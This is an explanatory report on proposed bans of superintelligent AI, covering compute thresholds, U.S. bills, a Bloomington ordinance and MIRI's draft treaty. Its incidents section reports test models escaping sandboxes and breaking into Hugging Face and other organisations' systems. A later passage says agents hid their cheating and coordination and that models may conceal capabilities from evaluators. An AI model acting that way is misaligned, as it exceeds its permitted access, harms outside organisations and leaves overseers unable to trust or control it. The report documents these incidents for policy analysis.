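# Treaties and National Laws Against Dangerous AI Development: Options, Enforcement and U.S. Policy

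## What it would mean to make AI development unlawful

A prohibition on AI development is a legal rule that forbids people to build certain AI systems, whether or not a finished system has harmed anyone. Governments could adopt one through a treaty, national laws, or a treaty implemented by national laws. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills proposed in the United States and the United Kingdom to create such a prohibition. Most AI laws now in force allow developers to build models and regulate what they disclose, what precautions they take, or how anyone may use the models.

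### How a frontier model is made

The proposals mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To build one, a company needs thousands of specialised chips, which it can buy or rent, and a data centre with enough electricity, cooling and cabling to run them together. "Compute" usually means the chips' processing power or the chips themselves. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia.

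The training run is the computation that produces the model. A model consists largely of weights, numbers that together determine how it responds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts their number at hundreds of billions to trillions. In the main phase of training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The software repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, and nobody can set the weights by hand afterwards to give it a particular goal.

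The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, each called a FLOP. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that practical rate, one chip would need more than 300 years for a run of that size, while ten thousand chips would need about twelve days. Many proposals for a prohibition start with chips because ten thousand specialised processors are harder to copy and hide than software.

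After this process, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, the developer trains it further on worked examples and by rewarding good answers or completed tasks. Post-training has often needed much less compute than the main run. This makes it harder to regulate, because someone could make an existing model more capable without a run large enough to attract attention. Deployment comes last, when the developer lets customers use the model. The company's own staff may already have been using it for some time, including for research on its successor.

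Using AI in AI research is the starting point for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement. If each generation speeds up work on the next, capabilities could rise faster than people can test them. The feared result is superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

The word "superintelligence" has no settled legal meaning. Scher and colleagues use it only for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the U.S. Congress, also includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. U.S. officials may now use the word to mean any AI. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he was renaming AI "superintelligence", according to The News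 International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026), and VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster, has since used "SI" for AI in general.

### Treaties, statutes and promises

The instruments that governments and companies use differ most in what follows when someone breaks them.

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, binds people and companies directly. A prosecutor or regulator can take a violator to court, which can impose a fine, order the conduct to stop or, for a crime, send someone to prison. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the Sanders–Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years and the forced dissolution of companies, but it was still in committee in November 2026.

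A treaty binds states. If one state breaks it, the others may protest, go to whatever court or council the treaty provides, impose sanctions, or stop meeting their own obligations, but no police force can make that state comply. In many countries, a treaty applies to a private laboratory only after the legislature passes a statute to implement it, so a worldwide ban on building some kind of AI would in practice need both a treaty and national statutes. A declaration, which is a text that governments endorse together, is weaker because it isn't legally binding, and a government that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

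In the United States the president can also issue an executive order, an instruction that executive branch officials must follow and that the next president can revoke. It can compel a private company only if it rests on power the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress. That power can be considerable. Fortune (2026) reported that access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models stopped entirely for several weeks so that the company could comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. In both cases the government restricted access to models that already existed.

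A company that makes a voluntary commitment can usually withdraw it. If the commitment misled customers, a consumer-protection agency might act; otherwise critics can do little but complain. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders's office has criticized earlier promises, in which large AI companies indicated that they would halt development if it outpaced their safeguards. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the office said that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words."

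No jurisdiction appears to have a law in force that bans building a general-purpose model above some stated size or capability. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring. It allows companies to build the largest models but requires them to assess and reduce the risks. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

The closest approach to a ban has come from Bloomington, Indiana, a university city whose council tried two of these instruments in 2026. In June it voted 9–0 for a resolution, City of Bloomington's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which called for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, but prohibited nothing. On November 4 it voted 7–0 for an ordinance against distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced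 on November 19 that she would not sign it, which under Indiana law amounts to a veto. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, reported that the council could override her on December 2 with six votes out of nine. Even then, the ordinance would not restrict training.

### Why the question became live in 2026

According to MeriTalk, the reasons Sanders's office gave for the bill included several incidents in which AI models being tested broke into other organisations' systems. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also accessed four other publicly available services. Anthropic disclosed that in three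 cases its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it an internet connection.

None of these incidents required superintelligence, and in Meta's case human error made the incident possible. The incidents are better evidence that developers struggle to contain their current systems than that any particular future system will escape. All of them happened during testing, so a statute that applied only when a company releases a product would not have covered them, but one that applied to development might have.

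On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers at launch, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signers asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted. They argued that no single company or country can slow down alone. In game-theory terms, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety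 slowdown* (2026), every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but each loses ground if it slows while its rivals do not.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, divided the case behind the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. It found the first claim uncertain but supported by some evidence. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation by 2028, and in one open-ended AI safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. It is less clear whether automation is already speeding up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI, an independent research institute,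 saw no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP thought the other two claims rested more on qualitative argument, though it could not rule them out.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likened political institutions confronted with AI to a wise, ponderous tree that takes a full day to say hello. On September 12 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that it set out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. By December, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second part of the September essay, with five elements that he wants in AI legislation.

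### Prohibit, prepare to slow down, or leave alone

People who want to prohibit superintelligence argue mainly that humans could lose control of it. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and have drafted a treaty, argue that nobody knows how to align an advanced AI with human values, and that current models lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts. They think humanity would get only one attempt to align a system far more capable than people. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and Scher and colleagues consider even that intolerable because societies take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure comes from surveys and personal judgement, and no one has a way to measure the risk, but the argument would still hold if the risk were much lower.

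Sanders also argues that a few technology companies should not decide humanity's future. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments not to wait for another warning. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a prohibition, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. They disagree about how long a ban should last. Sanders wants a permanent ban, while Scher and colleagues would lift theirs once developers can proceed safely, possibly after decades. The institute's statement also allows for its prohibition to end.

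Amodei, Altman, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, have all suggested that they would support managing the pace of development. This middle position is attractive because nobody has to settle now how dangerous the technology will become. Under IFP's conditional version, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Progress might still be much faster than it is today.

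Advocates of a ban think that is too little. Sanders compares the situation to a car heading for a cliff, whose driver should brake and not just ease off the accelerator. Aguirre's *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed calls for pacing but said the situation demands practical solutions. The companies may also have a financial motive for preferring a slowdown. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* observed that their valuations depend on continued breakthroughs, which a permanent ban, unlike a gradual slowdown, would cut off. The two camps seem to differ chiefly over whether anyone would recognise the dangerous threshold in time to act. They agree that a country acting alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in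 about six months.

Trump is the most prominent opponent of any such limit. He has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI because such rules would destroy its potential, VOA reported in November. He has also called AI "almost completely good" and said that people must watch it carefully, so he objects more to binding limits than to vigilance. IFP, which favours preparing to slow down, warns that a slowdown could delay economic growth and cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up beneficial capabilities, surrender the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. If superintelligence is distant, or turns out to be controllable, a ban would bring these losses and risks for no benefit.

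### What any prohibition has to settle

Bloomington's ordinance was minor, but the argument over it raised most of the difficulties that a national or international ban would face, including how to define what is forbidden. In Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026), Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared the ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote the ordinance, granted that experts disagree about the threshold and that the ban was unenforceable for now.

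Breaches may also be hard to detect. Thomson, who acknowledged that AI carries risks, doubted that the city could enforce the ordinance without monitoring private digital activity. A ban on training poses a different problem, because a large run needs a building full of chips that inspectors might find, but a smaller run, or research on better methods, could leave much less for them to see.

The possible penalties for a detected violation depend on who is enforcing the law. Rollo admitted that a fine of $2,500 a day would be insignificant to OpenAI, but he hoped that hundreds of cities would pass similar laws and force higher levels of government to act. A national legislature can threaten prison or the dissolution of a company. Countries can act against one another with measures ranging from protest to sanctions to force. A country that never joined a treaty has not broken it, so the members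 would need some other ground for acting against it.

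## Defining what is forbidden: capabilities and compute thresholds

A capability definition describes a forbidden AI system by what it can do. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies, whatever the resulting model can do. Legislators care about capability, but developers can measure it only once a model exists. Developers can calculate compute before training starts, but it is a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. The Sanders–Casar bill and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues both combine the two methods.

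### What counts as superintelligence

The definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act narrowed within three weeks. The summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3, 2026 covered systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks," as well as any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the definition in the Senate bill, which Sanders introduced on September 23, as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains."

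The September 3 wording would arguably have covered a system as good as a competent person at many kinds of office work, so it might have outlawed products already on sale. The later wording covers only systems that are better than people in most domains.

The bill also has a separate test, which Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes as the ability to plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity." A system could be worse than people at most things and still meet this test if, for instance, it were exceptionally good at designing pathogens. The September 3 summary gave "undermining" the U.S. government as one form of disempowerment, which a court might have stretched to cover propaganda. The wording that Common Dreams quotes mentions only overthrowing the government.

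Neither test depends on whether people can control the system. Yet *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, said the purpose was to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control." A system that outperformed people in most domains would be illegal even if its developer could show that it always obeyed. Supporters of a permanent ban will see no problem with that, but those who want a ban only until developers solve the control problem might prefer a definition that mentions control.

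According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, and Casar has said that it targets recursive self-improvement. Programmers at AI companies already use AI models to write code for the next ones, so unless the bill restricts only some degree or kind of help, it could cover tools that are nowhere near superintelligent.

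Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) uses a different definition. According to the bill-summary site CongressDocket, its elements include superhuman cognitive performance and "long-term autonomous operation." A system that answered questions brilliantly but never acted for long without supervision might therefore fall outside Hawley's definition, while the Sanders–Casar bill would cover it.

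The definition of superintelligence matters less in Hawley's bill, S. 2938, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than forbid superintelligence. The programme would, among other things, help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence. Officials can study a loosely defined danger, but a loose definition causes more trouble in the Sanders–Casar bill, where it determines what counts as a crime.

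The narrowest definition, used by Scher and colleagues, is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Read literally, it would exempt a system that surpassed everyone at every task but one. Their draft treaty avoids this problem by also limiting training. It forbids superintelligence by name, but those limits are meant to stop developers much earlier, before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research.

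### Whether a developer could know in advance

American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a developer planning a training run would have to judge whether the finished model will exceed human performance in most domains, and several parts of that question have no agreed answer.

"Human" could mean the average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, working with or without a computer. "Most domains" requires a list of domains and a way to count them. Models might meet the definition years earlier if the list consists of written exams than if it includes running a company or raising a child. The reported definition leaves these points open, though an agency could settle them by regulation.

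Even if developers could measure dangerous capabilities perfectly, they would still have to guess before training whether a model will have them. Engineers can often estimate from small trial runs how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at predicting which skills will come with that accuracy. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably foresee when dangerous capabilities will appear, and treat this as a reason to set limits well below the level suspected to be dangerous.

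The disempowerment test is even harder because nobody can run it, so evaluators would have to infer the answer from partial skills such as breaking into networks or deceiving supervisors. A model might also conceal what it can do, so a reassuring result would not prove that it lacks the capability. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and coordination.

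The bill partly answers these objections through the state of mind it requires. The Standard reports that the bill's prison terms apply to individuals who "recklessly" breach certain provisions. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk. A prosecutor would not need to prove that a developer knew the model would be superintelligent, but a developer who was honestly surprised would have a defence. This could reward ignorance, because a company whose own forecasts pointed to superhuman performance would be more exposed to prosecution than one that never made a forecast.

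The definition would probably work better as an instruction to a regulator. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and companies would then need a charter from it. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the sponsors' section-by-section summary lists a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Officials with access to a model could act on such signs before anyone proved that it met the definition. They would still need a simpler trigger to decide which projects to examine, and the bill uses compute.

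### Counting the operations

For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments the model reads. For each token, the software performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

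The developer chooses N and D before the run begins, so it knows in advance whether the run will cross a compute threshold. It can't be certain in advance whether the resulting model will meet a capability definition.

The formula overestimates compute for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, unless it counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues report for R1. With 671 billion, it gives about 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times as much. A legal threshold should therefore be defined by the operations that the chips actually perform, with the formula used only to estimate them.

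The Sanders–Casar bill and S. 2938 both count "integer or floating-point operations." Chips can represent numbers in either format, and a law that counted only one type of operation would encourage developers to switch to the other.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* of the draft treaty gives three thresholds. The table compares them with those in the main laws and bills.

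| Training compute | Instrument | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Run needs approval and monitoring | Proposed |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Ban on post-training of this size | Proposed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Ban on all training of this size | Proposed |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk, with extra duties | In force |
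| At least 10²⁵ operations | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause, then a charter requirement | Bill in committee, November 2026 |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Duties to publish safety information | In force |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | S. 2938 | Testing programme compulsory; no deployment without it | Bill |
| 10²⁶ operations | FRONTIER Act (reported figure) | Marks out the models it covers | Proposed |

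The highest figure is ten thousand times the lowest, partly because the thresholds serve different purposes. California's threshold identifies a few developers who must publish documents, and if it is set too high, some documents go unpublished. The treaty's threshold is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and its drafters think setting it too high could be fatal.

Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP although models above that threshold were already in wide use, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their treaty would let people keep using both models but ban training new ones at that scale. Both models fall below the 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. According to MIRI, about 30 models had crossed that higher threshold as of 2025, starting with GPT-4.

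### What the thresholds mean in chips

At the practical speed given earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. A frontier company with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in about seven hours, 10²⁵ in three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Chips can run faster when they use less precise numbers, which would shorten all of these times without changing the number of operations.

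The draft treaty would require clusters of more than 16 chips to move into monitored facilities. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The two limits work together because a group that kept its cluster just small enough to avoid monitoring would need years to complete a forbidden training run, which would give other countries that long to notice.

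The same cluster could, however, pass the lower 10²² monitoring threshold in less than three weeks without an inspector present, so at that scale the treaty would depend on people reporting their own runs. Ten such clusters working together could reach 10²⁴ in about six months, if the connections between them did not slow them down.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

A threshold fixed in FLOP becomes less strict over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match what originally took 3³ × 10²⁴, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could obey the treaty's ban and still produce a model that would originally have needed a run well above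 the Sanders–Casar line.

The result depends heavily on the rate. If the compute needed fell by a factor of six each year, then after three years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to do what first took 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the highest threshold in the table.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times. Over three years, the same 10²⁴ FLOP would become equivalent to between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁶. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year. These figures describe research done mostly by people, and the rate could rise if AI systems take over more of the work.

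In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in small models and could account for only a small part of the gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. Much of the rest came from improvements that help more as training runs get larger, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Small models had therefore improved much more slowly than the overall estimate implied. If that pattern continues, a low threshold such as 10²² may lose its effectiveness more slowly than one at 10²⁶.

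Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold saving in compute, which Scher and colleagues equate to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could plan for a steady threefold gain, but a jump as large as the transformer's might arrive between two reviews of the threshold. The treaty addresses this by restricting the research that produces such gains, while the bills rely mainly on revising the threshold.

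10²⁴ FLOP can achieve the same results on any chip, but faster chips make it cheaper and quicker to reach. This is why the treaty measures clusters in H100-equivalents rather than by the number of chips.

### Compute outside the main training run

The formula describes a single pass of training, but developers also improve models afterwards. If a law counted each stage separately, a company could divide its work into stages that each stayed below the threshold. California's law closes this gap by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications to the original total.

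The draft treaty instead sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, which still allows a good deal of it. Suppose a developer improves a model with 100 billion parameters by letting it attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate and about 6 to learn from. The limit would therefore allow about 125 billion tokens, or 12.5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. It is unknown whether that is enough to make an existing model dangerous. This calculation assumes that the law counts the computation used to generate the attempts as training. If it counted only the learning, the developer could run about a third more attempts.

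The Sanders–Casar bill is blunter. The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. The size of the modification would not matter, so a company could not get around the pause by making many small improvements. But a hospital that slightly adjusted a large open model to read its own records might also break the law.

Distillation lets a developer avoid a large training run. The developer has a strong model produce answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several such models, made by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model, R1. The largest had 70 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the amount at which the treaty's monitoring would begin. That figure excludes the compute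 that went into R1.

Distillation does more to spread capabilities than to create new ones, because it requires a stronger model to copy from. A ban that stopped developers from building larger models would also limit what others could distil. It would do little about models that already exist, and a law with a high threshold would leave many powerful models available to copy.

A harder problem is that training thresholds don't count compute used at run time. A developer can make a finished model more effective by letting it reason for longer, or by running many copies and choosing the best answer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's o-series models, which began this approach, may be an early sign that their treaty relies too heavily on training compute. They accept this weakness for now because it lets people keep using existing AI. If a model that could cause a catastrophe at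 run time already existed, governments would also have to control how people used it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

### Thresholds as filters

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede these points but reply that a threshold does not have to measure danger. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argued that compute should serve as a first filter because it is easy to calculate and available before training. Regulators can then use it to choose which models to test more closely. Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

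The EU AI Act uses its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP largely as a filter. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. If the threshold misclassifies a model, the company has to do some paperwork, or the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply later than they should.

The argument is weaker when applied to a ban. The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without any test of what the model would do, although its technical body could authorise certain specialised runs, such as those for medicine. The treaty therefore uses compute as a proxy for danger, which is easiest to defend if one accepts the drafters' view that waiting for a test result would be too late.

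Either use requires someone to revise the number. The secretary of the new department would adjust the Sanders–Casar threshold every year. Under S. 2938, according to CongressDocket, the Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but Congress would have to approve it. At a threefold yearly gain, the threshold would weaken ninefold if a proposal waited two years in Congress. The treaty's thresholds could be revised fastest. MIRI describes a technical body that could test new models and update the thresholds, subject to a veto by members of the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China. The body's head could make an emergency change without the council's approval, for up to thirty days.

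A secretary who can adjust the threshold can also raise it, so one who disliked the Sanders–Casar restrictions might weaken them without going back to Congress, unless the final law limited increases.

The drawback of lowering a threshold is that each reduction brings more ordinary computing under the law. Suppose the treaty's limits were cut to a third every year to keep pace with better algorithms. After three years, monitoring would begin at about 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the limit on unmonitored clusters would have dropped from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.6. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the new cluster limit would equal between two and six home computers. A single home computer with a third of an H100's capacity could cross the monitoring threshold in about a month.

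Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think trying would be morally undesirable. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about small models, the limits might not need to fall so quickly. Otherwise, governments that relied on compute alone would eventually have to choose between a threshold that no longer prevented much and one low enough to cover computers in people's homes.

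## What a treaty could require

A compute threshold restrains a government only if someone outside that government can inspect its training runs and object to them. Most of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets out who would do this and what powers they would have. The draft has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each, and is the most detailed text of its kind. It has no legal force, and Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept it. They expect governments to divide its contents among several agreements.

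### Purpose and governing bodies

Under Article I, each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to stop anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows at what point development becomes dangerous, the promise would also cover work that materially advances towards superintelligence. Parties would have to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures that other parties take against development in countries outside the agreement.

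Article II's working definition of superintelligence is an AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the parties would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. A government that discovered an illegal run would not need to prove what the developer intended. But a university that exceeded the limit by mistake would initially face the same presumption as a secret state project.

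Article III sets up an Executive Council and a technical body. The United States and China would initially sit on the council, which would take new decisions only by consensus. Its members would pay the regular budget, and other governments could join its discussions by invitation. The technical body would revise the thresholds, track chips and review training runs.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version that spread this power more widely. It proposed an agency in which every party had a vote and a fifteen-member council that decided most matters by majority. Scher and colleagues prefer the smaller council because it can act faster and reflects who leads in AI. However, it would let the United States or China veto a challenge inspection (a short-notice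 visit to a suspected site) on its own territory, which a majority of the fifteen-member council could have ordered over its objection.

The November draft partly makes up for this. The United States and China would each do their own verification through their intelligence agencies, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the choice of verifiers as a trade-off. Some arrangements are easier for governments to accept or expose fewer secrets, but countries that distrust one another also need evidence they can believe.

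### What members would have to do

Article IV bans training above the upper thresholds and requires approval for medium-sized runs. Before such a run, the developer's government would report the code, the data and the expected compute. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site, wherever it was, and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause.

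In the book's version, a run could go ahead if the agency had not answered within 30 days, and the agency would keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation. The November draft does not let runs go ahead by default, and it shares information about declared runs with the U.S. and Chinese governments. A European company would therefore have to show its training code and data to inspectors from the two countries where its main competitors are based. The ban on inspectors removing storage devices or data would not stop them from remembering what they read.

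Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members would have to bring every cluster above the size limit into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor its use continuously. Owners would keep their chips and could go on running existing models, but they would need the technical body's approval to move chips. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Factories that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap yearly production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips for a sudden breakout.

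The next articles restrict research that would make the training limits useless and protect whistleblowers who report violations. A government accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself, and the permitted responses range from sanctions to military force as a last resort.

### Revision and withdrawal

Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. Other members can suggest changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they can't block an amendment. The United States and China could therefore change all other members' obligations without their consent.

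Under Article XV, the treaty would have no expiry date, but a member that disliked the result could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still act against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond the precedents they readily found. A great power determined to leave would probably ignore the terms, and their main effect would then be to make clear that it had broken the treaty.

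*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months' notice instead. Finke imagines an outside country that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free to respond before the data centre was finished, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. He assumes that members cannot reliably stop outsiders from obtaining chips. If export controls worked as well as the November draft requires, the notice period could be longer.

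Neither text settles when the restrictions should end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as several years of success in alignment research and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Finke examined the exit terms of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. He thinks companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the wording of any precise condition, whatever its purpose. A panel of experts could use judgement instead, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its decision. He recommends restricting development for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming it.

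### What each member would give up

The United States would give up its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, let American inspectors into its data centres, and have its young chip industry monitored. Both would risk inspectors learning military or commercial secrets, although the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

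Other countries would help write the rules and, under them, give up the right to build their own frontier AI industry. In return they could own large clusters and buy chips under supervision, which the draft would deny to non-members. They would also gain some assurance that neither superpower was about to build AI that endangered them.

Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for chips. Taiwan might find this harder to accept than the nuclear arrangement, because China would have a veto on the council overseeing the inspectors.

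### Weaker agreements

Two years earlier, Miotti (2023) and Akash Wasil had published a much shorter draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Its cap matched the upper training limit that MIRI later chose, but the draft was stricter in that it would have banned possessing and using systems above the cap as well as developing them. Those systems included GPT-4, which was already on sale. The MIRI draft lets people keep using such models.

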